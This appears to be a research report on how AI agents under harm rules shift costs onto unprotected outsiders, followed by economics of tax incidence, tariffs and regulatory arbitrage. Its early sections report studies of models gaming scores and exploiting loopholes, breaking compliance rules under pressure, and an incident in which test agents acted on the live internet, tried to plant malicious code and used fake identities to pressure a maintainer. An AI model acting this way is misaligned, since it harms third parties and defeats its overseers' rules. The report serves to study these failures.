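The rate of harm varied widely between models. In the two versions of the experiment, which had different warm-up tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash did harm in 75.2% and 42.5% of its completed favours on traps. The rates were 70.3% and 52.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 49.7% and 25.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rates were only 0% and 1.4%, because it usually found the safe change. This suggests that an AI system can be helpful without harming outsiders.

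They then tried to reduce the harm, using GPT-6 Luna on trap tasks only. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks on which agents did favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents which earlier changes had broken another team's tests cut the harmful share further, to 20.7%, while favours rose to 87% of tasks.

Information alone therefore removed about half of the harm in the benchmark, FavorBench. The safe change to the software was as good for the requesting agent's task as the harmful one, so an agent that learned about the damage could avoid it without giving anything up. Better forecasts would not stop the depot agent from cutting the contractor's payment, because the safe option would require it to give up 60 a day. Feedback is therefore likely to work best on harm that comes from ignorance, which is mostly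 what FavorBench contains.

A separate test compared two rules. The first restricted whom an agent could ask for a change, and the harmful share of favours stayed almost the same, at 44.4% compared with 44.7%. The second told each agent to edit only what its own task required. This ended the favours and the harm they caused, but agents that needed help could no longer finish their tasks. Neither rule named a protected party, so the experiment could not show a rule moving harm from one group to another.

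### Keeping to the wording and defeating the purpose

In all the experiments described so far, the outsiders lost because no rule covered them. The depot agent did have a rule, and it obeyed the wording while the workers still lost 30. Several studies have examined this second kind of case, in which an agent obeys the wording of a rule and outsiders still lose.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reproduce real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented, each with a planted loophole, and the last 20 retell the invented ones in fictional worlds.

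The training loop works as follows.

1. A language model reads the rules, the scoring method and a list of patches, which are amendments that close loopholes it has already found. It writes a group of plans for scoring as highly as possible.
2. A second model translates each plan into actions, applies the simulator's fixed rules about their effects, and calculates an outcome score.
3. The training method turns the scores into rewards and adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to write plans like the better ones.
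4. Each successful loophole leads to a new patch, which goes into the instructions for the next round.

A plan that breaks a patch gets a reward of 0. Any other valid plan gets

R = η + q,

where q is its rank within the group, from 0 to 1, and η is 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. Nothing in this formula refers to the purpose of the regulation. A plan that achieves what the legislators wanted and a plan that defeats it get the same reward if they score the same.

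For the real regulations, Liu and colleagues knew which patches the authorities had eventually adopted. The trained model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61.25% of them without being told to look for loopholes. But the untrained model found 53.75% when it was sampled for the same number of plans, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also took these loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, so they may already have been in the model's pretraining data. In the fictional worlds, where memory should help less, the untrained model did better than the one trained there (60.6% against 52.1%). The results are strong evidence that optimising a score leads language models to loopholes, but weaker evidence that training makes the models much better at finding them.

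The result held for four other models, which found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes after the same training. The model that ran the simulation also judged whether a plan matched a known loophole, and it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases.

#### What failed to stop it

The first defence was a larger penalty. Liu and colleagues multiplied every negative term in the scoring by a factor they varied from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. The depot agent's score, G(a) − λH(a), would lead us to expect roughly this result. Raising λ increases the penalty for harms counted in H, but a loophole is useful because its harm is not counted there.

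Changes to the training method did little better. On three high-stakes regulations, the most effective change lowered the share of loopholes found from 0.70 to 0.57 by making the model try a narrower range of plans.

Patches also had limited effect. In a longer test, the model trained for 100 rounds on five of the regulations. Its best scores levelled off early, but it kept finding loopholes to the end. Many of the patches banned a visible feature of an earlier plan but not the underlying mechanism. In the environments based on drug patents and credit cards, later plans followed the wording of the patches and kept the same mechanism. At the depot, a patch of this kind would forbid the contractor to stop unloading lorries, and the contractor would stop doing some other task instead.

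When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model whether its own plans were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It did better when a plan had obvious legal or ethical overtones, and worse when the plan relied on vague procedures or on how several institutions interact. Refusals hardly helped, because models often declined a direct request to list loopholes but almost never declined to write the highest-scoring plan.

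SocioHack is the best evidence here for compliance that defeats a rule's purpose, but it does not measure who loses. Its outcome score measures how well the party following the rules does, such as a traveller looking for a cheap fare. Many of the regulations exist to protect someone, and the loopholes presumably often harm that person, but the simulator does not record this harm. Liu and colleagues tested standard defences used in training a model, but not expert review of the rules or monitoring after release.

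#### Knowing what the rule was for

A model might exploit a loophole because it misunderstood the instruction. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, checked for this by also asking models what the other person wanted.

In their first experiment, Choi and colleagues gave a model a number of objects, told it to keep as many as it could, and required it to comply with a user's request. The user asked for "some" of the objects. Handing over one satisfies the wording, but the user almost certainly wanted more. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked whether the user wanted one object or several, it always answered correctly. Neither the price of the objects nor the number it held made much difference, and it would hand over just one even when it held 10,000.

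The second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on which two parts the reader groups together. Models applied such rules in a card game and to an invented tax. In each pair of cases, Choi and colleagues swapped the two payoffs, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would earn an average payoff. The stronger models earned more than that, so they sometimes chose the reading with the higher payoff. Even the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this far less than it could have. The tax results are harder to interpret, because many models believed that the government would prefer them to pay less.

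In the third experiment, Choi and colleagues gave models 36 stories from research on how people use loopholes and asked them to choose between complying, exploiting the loophole and refusing. The models that had exploited the word "some" also tended to choose the loophole here. People are more careful with a boss than with an equal, but the models' choices did not consistently differ in this way.

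All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and some behaved quite differently from the others. Smaller models trained to reason at length did not exploit the word "some". The instructions also created the conflict deliberately, by giving the model a goal opposed to the user's, and the person who lost was the one giving the instruction, not an outsider. The results still limit one of the more hopeful possibilities for the depot, that an agent might interpret its rule by its purpose, because an agent can know the purpose and still act on the wording.

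#### Breaking a rule openly

AI agents don't always follow even the wording of a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each had to choose among five suppliers of printer toner. Three lacked an environmental certificate and charged between $2,800 and $3,100. The two with the certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800 and were slower. The instructions mentioned a state regulation on using certified suppliers.

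Okamoto and colleagues tested three wordings of the regulation at four levels of enforcement, from no mention of a fine to a large fine with a likely audit, and repeated each combination 25 times. Overall compliance, meaning the choice of a certified supplier, ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These totals need some care because one of the wordings says that the certificate is not mandatory. Under that wording, a model that bought the cheaper toner counted as non-compliant, although its instructions allowed the purchase.

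The results for the strictest wording do not have this problem. With no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied, and the other two complied 96% and 83% of the time.

Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 34% and 48%, respectively, while five models stayed at 100%. Gemini returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit was likely.

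The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so risking an unlikely fine of the same amount was cheaper on average than complying. In the depot example, a charge too small to change the agent's choice does no harm, but in this experiment a small fine made some models less compliant than no fine at all. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. However, the added text also revealed that enforcement was weak, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that information from the effect of the fine.

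Ordinary workplace pressure also reduced compliance. When the regulation had neutral wording and a small fine, mentioning an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less.

In 96% of these violations, the model mentioned the regulation and recommended the cheaper supplier anyway. The study shows that an agent can choose a saving for the company over a rule meant to benefit outsiders, even when the rule is in its instructions. It also suggests that any test of cost-shifting has to check first whether the agent obeys its rule at all. Because the violations were open, the study provides little evidence about compliance on paper, and it does not measure the environmental harm that the regulation was meant to prevent.

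### The 2026 incident with a software maintainer

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute's statement that the maintainer noticed the code and refused to approve it. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

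The agent pressured the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to get its task done, which resembles cost-shifting. But the agent was not obeying a harm rule by choosing a victim the rule didn't cover. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access, turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse, and not told the models to stay off the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the same account of the access and the safeguards.

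It is also unclear whether the agent understood that its actions were real. Axios reports that the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent realised this, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would give an agent a rule that protects one party, check that the agent obeys it, and measure what everyone else loses. The test would also need to run the agent without the rule. If the agent squeezes the contractor even when it is free to cut the workers' pay, the rule has not shifted the loss onto the contractor. The depot figures show what the argument predicts.

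| Rule (invented figures, per day) | Predicted choice | Workers lose | Contractor and drivers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cut warehouse pay | 100 | 0 |
| No direct harm to the workers | Squeeze the contractor | 30 | 70 |
| No cuts to the workers' pay or the contractor's payment | Reorganise the routes | 0 | 0 |

The rule causes a displacement of 70, the difference between the first two rows of the last column. An agent that cared about everyone's losses, or that interpreted the rule broadly enough, would reorganise the routes in the second row as well. It might also warn its manager that the cheap way of obeying the rule would hurt other people, so the experiment should record such warnings as a separate outcome.

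The experimenters would then vary the cost of the harmless option, reorganising the routes. If the agent is motivated by the saving, it should shift costs onto the contractor when reorganising costs 80 but not when it costs 15. An agent that still did so at 15 would have some other reason. In some runs, the experimenters should also tell the agent about the unpaid unloading before it chooses. If that changes its decision, part of the problem was ignorance, as it seems to have been with the favours.

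The contractor is the hardest part of the experiment to build. A person or another AI agent has to play it, with its own profits to protect and several rounds in which to respond. Otherwise the experiment can measure the first loss of 100 but not the 50 that reaches the drivers or the 30 that comes back to the workers. The matched runs in CEO Arena offer a way to make the comparison while everyone adapts.

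A simpler first version could add a second bystander to Yang and colleagues' grid. The rule would forbid the assistant to reduce the first bystander's empowerment below its level with the random assistant, and the experimenters would measure the second bystander's empowerment with and without the rule. Only the assistant can move boxes in the present grid. If the bystanders could move them too, one could clear its own path by pushing a box into the other's, so the experiment would also include pass-through.

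## What does tax incidence show about who bears a cost?

None of these experiments measured how much of a cost an intermediary passes on, or to whom. Economists have studied that question since the nineteenth century because governments want to know who bears a tax. The statutory incidence of a tax is who must pay it to the government. Its economic incidence is how much worse off each party is after prices adjust. The depot's rule resembles a rule about statutory incidence because it limits whom the agent may bill.

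Tariffs, which are taxes on imported goods, show the difference between paying a tax and bearing its cost. In the United States the importer must pay the tariff, typically within ten days of the goods' arrival (Gopinath and Neiman, 2025, *The Incidence of Tariffs*). But the foreign seller may cut its price to keep the sale. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, uses the example of a $100 good and a 25% tariff. If the seller still charges $100, the importer pays $125 and bears the whole tariff. If the seller drops its price to $80, the tariff is $20 and the importer still pays $100 in total, so the seller bears the whole tariff. If the seller drops its price to $96, the tariff is $24 and the importer pays $120. The importer bears $20 of that tariff, or 83%, and the seller bears the other $4. In all three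 cases, the importer sends the money to the customs service.

### Deriving the split

In a competitive market, where no buyer or seller is large enough to set the price, the split depends on how strongly each side responds to price. Suppose sellers must hand over a tax of t on each unit. Buyers pay a price p, and sellers keep p − t. Let D(p) be the quantity that buyers want and S(p − t) the quantity that sellers offer. The price settles where

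D(p) = S(p − t).

Now raise the tax slightly from zero, and let ρ be the rise in the buyers' price per dollar of tax. The amount that sellers keep changes by ρ − 1. The two quantities must change equally, so

D′ρ = S′(ρ − 1), and therefore ρ = S′ / (S′ − D′),

where D′ and S′ are the slopes of demand and supply, and D′ is negative. Multiplying the top and bottom by price over quantity turns the slopes into elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Ignoring the minus sign on demand,

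buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, credit this analysis to Fleeming Jenkin, who published it in 1871–72.

With a supply elasticity of 1.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, buyers bear 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75%, of the tax. Suppose a good costs $10 before a $1 tax. Buyers end up paying $10.75, which is 7.5% more, so they buy 3.75% less. Sellers keep $9.75, which is 2.5% less, so they also offer 3.75% less, and supply still equals demand.

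| Who must hand over the $1 | Price on the label | Buyers pay in total | Sellers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $10.75 | $10.75 | $9.75 |
| Buyers | $9.75 | $10.75 | $9.75 |

If the government charges the buyers instead, buyers and sellers still bear the same shares of the tax. Buyers know they will owe another dollar, so they are willing to pay less at the till, and sellers have to accept the lower price.

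### The ability to walk away

Elasticity measures how much the quantity people buy or sell changes when the price changes. In this example, the sellers quickly switch to other products or customers when the price falls, while the buyers need the good and have few substitutes, so they keep buying at a higher price. The tax burden falls mostly on the side with fewer alternatives, regardless of which side is legally required to pay the tax.

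The contractor and its drivers are also on opposite sides of a market, with the drivers selling their labour. Together they lose 70, and the drivers bear 50 of it, or five-sevenths. If the price cut works like a tax on each hour of driving, the formula gives that split when the contractor's demand for drivers is 2.5 times as elastic as the drivers' supply of labour. This means the contractor can do without some of its drivers more easily than the drivers can find other work. If another haulage firm opened nearby and began hiring, the drivers' share would fall, even if the agent's rule and the contract stayed the same.

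### Markets with few sellers

A small town may have only one or two haulage firms. Weyl and Fabinger extended the theory to markets like this, where a seller can choose its price. Who hands over the tax still doesn't affect who bears it, but the rest of the calculation changes.

The simplest case is a monopolist with a constant cost c per unit and a straight-line demand curve, so that buyers take a − p units at price p. With a tax of t, its profit is

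(p − c − t)(a − p),

which is highest at p = (a + c + t) / 2. Each extra dollar of tax therefore raises the price by 50 cents, so the monopolist passes on half.

The monopolist and its buyers each lose more than half of what the tax raises. Let a be 20 and c be 4. Without a tax, the monopolist charges $12, sells 8 units and makes a profit of $64. A tax of $2 per unit raises the price to $13 and cuts sales to 7 units. Profit falls by $15 to $49, while the government collects only $14. The buyers lose $7.50, mostly because they pay a dollar more for each of the 7 units they still buy.

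Weyl and Fabinger explain why the losses exceed the revenue. The monopolist was already charging its most profitable price, so it can't recover any of a small tax by raising the price and bears the full amount. Buyers also lose, because a price that was already too high for them rises further. A firm with market power can therefore pass on a large part of a cost and still lose as much as if it had passed on nothing. The contractor's figures are simpler, since it passes on 80 and bears 20.

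How much of a tax a monopolist passes on also depends on the shape of demand. If buyers always cut their purchases by 2% when the price rises by 1%, a monopolist charges twice its cost, so a $2 tax raises the price by $4. With the straight-line demand above, more competition means more of the tax is passed on, because sellers have less profit from which to absorb it. If n identical sellers each choose how much to supply, they pass on n / (n + 1) of the tax, which is two-thirds for two sellers and 90% for nine.

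Large buyers can also shift the burden. Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues (2025) studied the American tariffs imposed in 2018 and found that the buyer and exporter in individual pairs of firms shared the cost, mainly because exporters' costs fell when dominant buyers ordered less. The delivery company may be such a buyer for its contractor.

### Who paid the 2025 tariffs?

In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on nearly every trading partner. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) reports that the average rate collected rose from 2.4% to 9.6% by December. Economists have detailed records of these imports, which should help them agree on who paid.

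Most of these studies found that American buyers bore nearly all of the cost of the tariffs. Gopinath and Neiman put the buyers' share at 94%, and Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put it at 90%, with a range of 80% to 100% depending on the method and period. Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) found a share of 96% in *America's own goal*, a report from Germany's Kiel Institute that used records of more than 25 million shipments. Amiti and colleagues at the New York Fed found nearly 90%, though the share fell from 94% in the first eight months of 2025 to 86% in November.

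Freund (2026) disagrees. *Tariff Incidence and Market Power* uses data on 50 trading partners and finds that foreign exporters absorbed 40% to 50% of the tariff increases. Freund's preferred estimate, given in the column *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, is that Americans bore 53%.

| Study | American buyers' share of the 2025 tariffs |
|---|---|
| Hinz and colleagues | 96% |
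| Gopinath and Neiman | 94% |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 90% |
| Amiti and colleagues | 94%, falling to 86% by November |
| Freund | about 53% |

#### Counting relationships or counting dollars

Freund attributes the gap to weighting. An ordinary regression gives equal weight to every combination of product and country, so a type of textile with $300 of imports a year counts as much as $82 billion of cars. Trade is concentrated. Of 18,643 product categories, the top 1% account for more than half of imports by value, and the bottom half for less than 1%. Within a product, the leading country typically supplies about half of imports.

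Suppose one exporter sells $91 million of goods and absorbs half of the tariff, while nine others sell $1 million each and absorb none. Buyers bear an average of 95% of the tariff if every exporter counts equally, but 54.5% if exporters are weighted by sales. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the typical exporter and the second is the buyers' share of the total tariff paid.

Freund found that the largest suppliers absorbed 50% to 65% of the tariff, while most of the smaller ones passed on all or nearly all of it. This may be because the largest exporters have the lowest costs and the widest profit margins, so they have more room to cut prices and more sales to lose.

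But weighting doesn't explain the whole gap. When Gopinath and Neiman weighted by trade value, American buyers still bore 88% to 91% of the 2025 tariffs, although that estimate is less precise. Weighting had a larger effect for the 2018–19 tariffs, lowering the buyers' share from 80% to about 64%. Freund's data run into January 2026, four months longer than Gopinath and Neiman's, and the two studies use different controls. If exporters gradually absorbed more of the tariffs, as the New York Fed's figures suggest, the later data would show a lower American share.

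#### Cheaper prices or cheaper goods

Critics also ask whether exporters cut their prices at all. Customs records give the total value and quantity of a shipment, not the price of each toy, so researchers divide value by quantity to get an average price. If importers respond to a tariff by ordering cheaper, flimsier toys, this average falls even though no exporter has offered a discount.

Durante and York raise this objection in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, written for the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington. They accept that Freund's controls remove some such changes, but not necessarily all. They draw on *Tariff Pass-Through and Import Reallocation* (Ahn, Rotunno and Ruta, 2026), which found that exporters in a given country did not cut their prices for a given product, but the product's average import price fell because buyers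 switched to cheaper countries. Part of this switch was to lower-quality goods.

That finding does not directly refute Freund, who compares prices within the same country and product, where switching between countries has no effect. For the quality objection to hold, buyers must have made a similar switch among the goods that one country sells. Toys provide a rough check. Freund reports that Chinese exporters of toys and dolls cut their prices by 22% when tariffs rose by 28 percentage points, absorbing about 80% of the increase. Gopinath and Neiman used official price indices that follow goods of constant quality, and found that American buyers bore about 105% of the tariff on toys. Nearly 80% of those imports came from China in 2024. The two results cover different periods, and the second includes toys from other countries, but a difference this large gives the quality objection some support.

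The dispute remains open, and estimates of the foreign share of the cost may be too high or too low. Durante and York point out that many "foreign exporters" are affiliates of American companies, so part of what looks like a foreign loss is American. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal note that their own estimates compare goods with larger and smaller tariff increases, and so miss any effect the tariffs had on all imports alike. If the tariffs lowered foreign wages generally, for example, exporters bore a cost that this comparison cannot detect.

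Anyone who audits an AI agent would also have to choose whether to weight losses by dollars or by people. An average over dollars shows who bore most of the cost but can hide small losses to hundreds of people, while an average over people shows those small losses but can hide who bore most of the cost.

### Refunds to the importer of record

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the president had imposed under an emergency-powers law. The refunds go to the importers of record, the businesses legally responsible for paying the tariffs. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that $166 billion is at stake for more than 330,000 importers, and that the government had paid back more than $115 billion by August. A court certified a class action for the importers on October 8. Their lawyers have asked the court to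 make refunds automatic for all of them, while the government wants to pay only those that sued. The government's reply is due on December 9. Those still waiting for their money include people who bought goods through a larger company that acted as the importer of record.

In the New York Fed's third case, which shows the effect of a refund, the exporter cut its price by $4 and the importer paid a $24 tariff. Suppose the importer also charged its customers $20 more.

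| Per item (illustration) | After the tariff | After a full refund |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exporter | loses $4 | loses $4 |
| Importer | 0 | gains $24 |
| Customers | lose $20 | lose $20 |
| Government | gains $24 | 0 |

Unless the importer shares the refund, it ends up $24 ahead and the people who bore the tariff get nothing. Durante and York similarly describe the refunds as at least partly a transfer from foreign exporters to American importers. The real outcome is less extreme, because many importers absorbed some of the cost themselves and some of the refund money is reaching consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down*.

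The same issue also arose with a later tariff. On December 2, 2026, two companies sued to protect importers' claims to more than $31 billion in refunds from a temporary 10% tariff that expired in July. James (2026), in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, reports that one of the companies, a food importer, says it passed some of the cost on to customers. The lawsuit would not require any importer to share a refund.

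A remedy for the depot could go wrong in the same way. If the delivery company discovered the harm and paid the contractor 100 in compensation, the contractor could keep all of it. It would then be 80 better off than before the price cut, while the drivers and warehouse workers would still be losing a combined 80.

### What follows for a harm constraint

The depot's rule restricts whom the agent may charge. In a single competitive market with flexible prices, such a rule would do nothing for the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the warehouse workers were employed through a staffing agency that made almost no profit. The agent could cut the agency's fee instead of the workers' wages, but the agency would then have to cut those wages by nearly as much.

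In the original example the rule does help the workers, because it moves the cost into a different market, haulage, where others absorb most of it before the rest returns to the workers. A direct harm constraint therefore protects people best when a cost has to pass through others who can absorb it before it reaches them.

Prices that cannot adjust also change who bears the cost. If the drivers already earned the minimum wage, the contractor could not take 50 out of their hourly pay. It would have to cut their hours, accept a smaller profit or trim its services further. Trimming services would put more of the burden on the warehouse workers.

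The theory also suggests asking, before the agent cuts the payment, whether the contractor could find another customer, whether the drivers could find another employer, and whether the workers could refuse to unload the lorries without risking their jobs. Whoever has the worst alternatives will probably bear the largest share of the cost. Often that will be the protected party, since people tend to write harm rules for those who can't easily protect themselves. In a longer chain, someone would have to ask these questions again at every link.

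The answers will be rough, because the depot manager can't see the contractor's books. Even economists with records of millions of shipments disagree about whether American buyers bore half of the tariffs or nearly all of them.

### Harms that do not behave like a tax

The formula applies to a monetary cost on each unit traded, and many harms don't take that form. If a warehouse worker injures his back unloading a lorry, an insurer may cover his medical bills and lost wages, but nobody can take over his pain. If the contractor saves money by running older lorries, people who live along the road breathe more exhaust. They aren't buying or selling anything, so they can't pass the harm on by raising a price or refusing to trade. Some monetary costs can't be passed on either. A fixed fine doesn't change which price earns a firm the most, so in the standard model the firm cannot recover it from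 customers, though a large enough fine might close the firm.

Shifting a cost can also increase it. Hinz and colleagues found that exporters in Brazil and India did not lower their prices when they faced steep American tariffs, but the volume of trade collapsed. The exporters bore almost none of the tariff itself, but they lost many sales. Estimates of who pays a tax leave out the losses from trades that the tax prevents.

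Smaller orders can add a further cost. In *Did Foreigners Pay America's Tariffs?* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Ganapati and Hottman examined the tariffs of 2018–19, when import prices rose by the full amount of the tariff. They found that shipments had become smaller and therefore more expensive per unit. After accounting for this, they found that exporters had passed on only 60% of the tariff. American buyers paid the full increase, exporters accepted less for themselves, and the difference went on less efficient shipping.

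Other firms may take advantage of the change. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, estimate that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. This figure is not comparable with the 90% at the border, because a shop price also covers rent, wages and other costs that the tariff does not apply to. About a third of the effect came through goods made in America. Some domestic producers paid more for imported materials, and some raised their prices only because competing imports had become more expensive. These indirect effects took nine to twelve months to appear. A check on the warehouse workers a week after the price cut might likewise miss harm that appears later.

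A cost may also change form as it is passed on. Bai, Jaccard and colleagues studied American tariffs on consumer goods and found that the prices of individual items rose only slightly. But shops replaced many items with others that cost more by weight, often because the packages were smaller, so the price per unit of weight rose about twice as much. A rule that checked only the price of each item would have missed about half of the increase. Similarly, the depot workers' pay stays the same, but they bear the cost by doing unpaid work.

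Costs sometimes shrink instead. Ahn and colleagues suggest that some importers may have switched to more efficient suppliers, which would have offset part of the tariff. If the contractor responded to the price cut by planning better routes and saved 40, only 60 would be left for anyone to bear. The formula also assumes the taxed transaction stays the same, but the parties can sometimes restructure it so that the tax no longer applies.

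## What does regulatory arbitrage show about rules that can be satisfied on paper?

Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity to get lighter legal treatment while its economic substance stays much the same. Victor Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, describes it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. Such gaps exist because the law has to sort transactions into categories, such as "share" or "employee", and no set of categories matches the economics exactly.

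Regulatory arbitrage is an ancient practice. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) cites research on financiers in ancient Israel who got around a ban on charging interest by combining other contracts into the equivalent of a loan. The term is recent, and people disagree about what it covers. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces the term to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation. Murray objects to using it for every kind of legal avoidance, because that makes all regulation look futile.

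Ordinary financial arbitrage tends to remove the opportunity it exploits. If the same good sells for $1 in one place and $2 in another, traders buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the prices meet. Partnoy points out that regulatory arbitrage doesn't have this effect. In one of his examples, a bank that holds a $100 share must also hold extra capital, which costs it $1. A derivative that gives the bank the same economic position requires less capital and costs it only 50 cents. The derivative continues to save 50 cents, no matter how many banks switch to it, until someone changes the regulation. An AI agent that finds a similar gap in a rule can therefore keep using it.

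The depot agent's price cut is only partly regulatory arbitrage. The workers' loss of 30 fits the definition, because extra work on their rota could cause them the same loss but would break the rule. The other 70 is a real change in who loses, though Fleischer counts this among the effects of arbitrage, which his abstract says shifts "the incidence of regulatory costs".

Getting round a rule need not be harmful, because the rule may be a bad one. Partnoy notes that exchange-traded funds grew partly because mutual funds had to follow costly rules on pricing. If the depot's rule stopped workers from taking extra paid shifts they wanted, getting round it might benefit everyone.

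### What restrains it, and whether it would restrain an agent

Elizabeth Pollman (2019), in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, asks why regulatory arbitrage isn't more common, given that it is profitable. She takes five restraints from Fleischer: the law itself, transaction costs, professional norms, ethics and politics. She adds public tolerance, which she calls social licence, and the fact that laws come in bundles. Neither was writing about AI agents, but some of these restraints would probably bind an agent less than they bind a firm run by people.

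Transaction costs are the clearest case. To restructure a deal, a firm has to think of the alternative, find someone to take the other side, and pay people to negotiate and draft it. An agent can do the thinking and drafting very cheaply. Suppose that without the agent, squeezing the contractor would have cost the delivery company 85 a day in lawyers' and managers' time instead of 20. Squeezing would then have netted only 15, compared with 20 from reorganising the routes, so the company would have reorganised the routes even though no rule protected the contractor. An agent cannot remove the whole cost, because the contractor still has to agree to the new price.

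Professional norms work on people who have something to lose, such as a lawyer who risks her licence if she approves a sham deal. An agent has no licence, and if it does work the company used to send to a lawyer, perhaps no licensed person will review the deal. Training might give an agent similar scruples, but the SocioHack experiments with simulated regulations give little reason to count on it.

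Reputational damage and political pressure fall on the agent's owner. Pollman gives the example of Uber, which avoided treating its drivers as employees. After a series of scandals in 2017 eroded public trust, the company faced more government oversight and restrictions on its licence to operate. Even if the agent's score includes the risk of such losses, they occur only once the public notices the harm, and a lower price on a haulage contract is hard to notice.

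Bundling laws together should deter an agent from regulatory arbitrage about as well as it deters a person. Pollman observes that California attracts innovative companies despite its high taxes because it also offers strong intellectual property protection and employment law that lets workers move easily between firms. A company that leaves to avoid the taxes gives up those benefits, and an agent maximising the company's profit would count that loss too.

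Aligning an agent more closely with its owner could even make arbitrage more likely. Partnoy reports a study by Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz of banks' use of a security designed to satisfy capital rules cheaply. Banks were more likely to issue it when their managers' interests were closer to those of shareholders. Managers also have reputations and careers to protect, so the finding is only a rough guide to software, but it fits Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment.

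### Clean power on paper

Electricity contracts in the western United States show how a firm can satisfy a rule on paper while the harm continues elsewhere. In 2013 California started a cap-and-trade programme, which limits total emissions and requires firms to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. The programme covers about 85% of the state's emissions. Because California imports about a third of its electricity, importers must also hold allowances for the emissions from the power they bring in. Otherwise utilities could have bought more power from coal plants in other states. Harm would then have fallen where the rule applied and risen elsewhere, which economists call leakage.

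An electricity importer's recorded emissions depend on which plant it has a contract with. But California shares one grid with the other western states, so changing the contracts doesn't necessarily change which plants run.

Suppose a coal plant and a hydroelectric plant outside California each generate 1,000 megawatt-hours a day. The coal plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the hydroelectric plant emits none. A California utility buys the coal power, and a utility in a state with no carbon price buys the hydroelectric power. Then the two utilities swap contracts.

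| Invented figures, per day | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| California utility buys from | coal plant | hydroelectric plant |
| Other state's utility buys from | hydroelectric plant | coal plant |
| Emissions recorded for California | 1,000 tonnes | 0 |
| Emissions recorded for the other state's utility | 0 | 1,000 tonnes |
| Actual emissions | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

If an allowance costs $20, the California utility saves $20,000 a day. If it pays the other utility $5,000 to agree to the swap, it still keeps $15,000. The swap stays profitable as long as only one of the states charges for carbon, although utilities will eventually run out of existing clean plants to trade.

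The leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the rule divided by the fall inside it. Here it is 1,000 / 1,000, or 100%. If the California utility had paid for a new wind farm instead and the coal plant had closed, the rate would have been 0. The rate can exceed 100%. If a gas plant in California cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, and a coal plant elsewhere emitted an extra 200 tonnes to generate the same electricity, the rate would be 200% and total emissions would rise.

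California bans such swaps under the name "resource shuffling". *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Policy* (Caron, Rausch and Winchester, 2015) used a model of the whole economy to estimate leakage with and without the ban. With no restrictions on imported power, emissions outside California rose by 45% of the reduction inside it. With imports included and shuffling banned, leakage fell to 9%, partly because the states that export electricity cut their own emissions. The 9% estimate assumes that utilities would obey the ban.

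In *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022) compared coal and gas plants in the western states with similar plants in the east and Texas after the programme began. They matched the plants by how heavily each had run at different times of day in 2009 and 2010. They also simulated the western grid under the programme's actual rules.

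| Leakage rate | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
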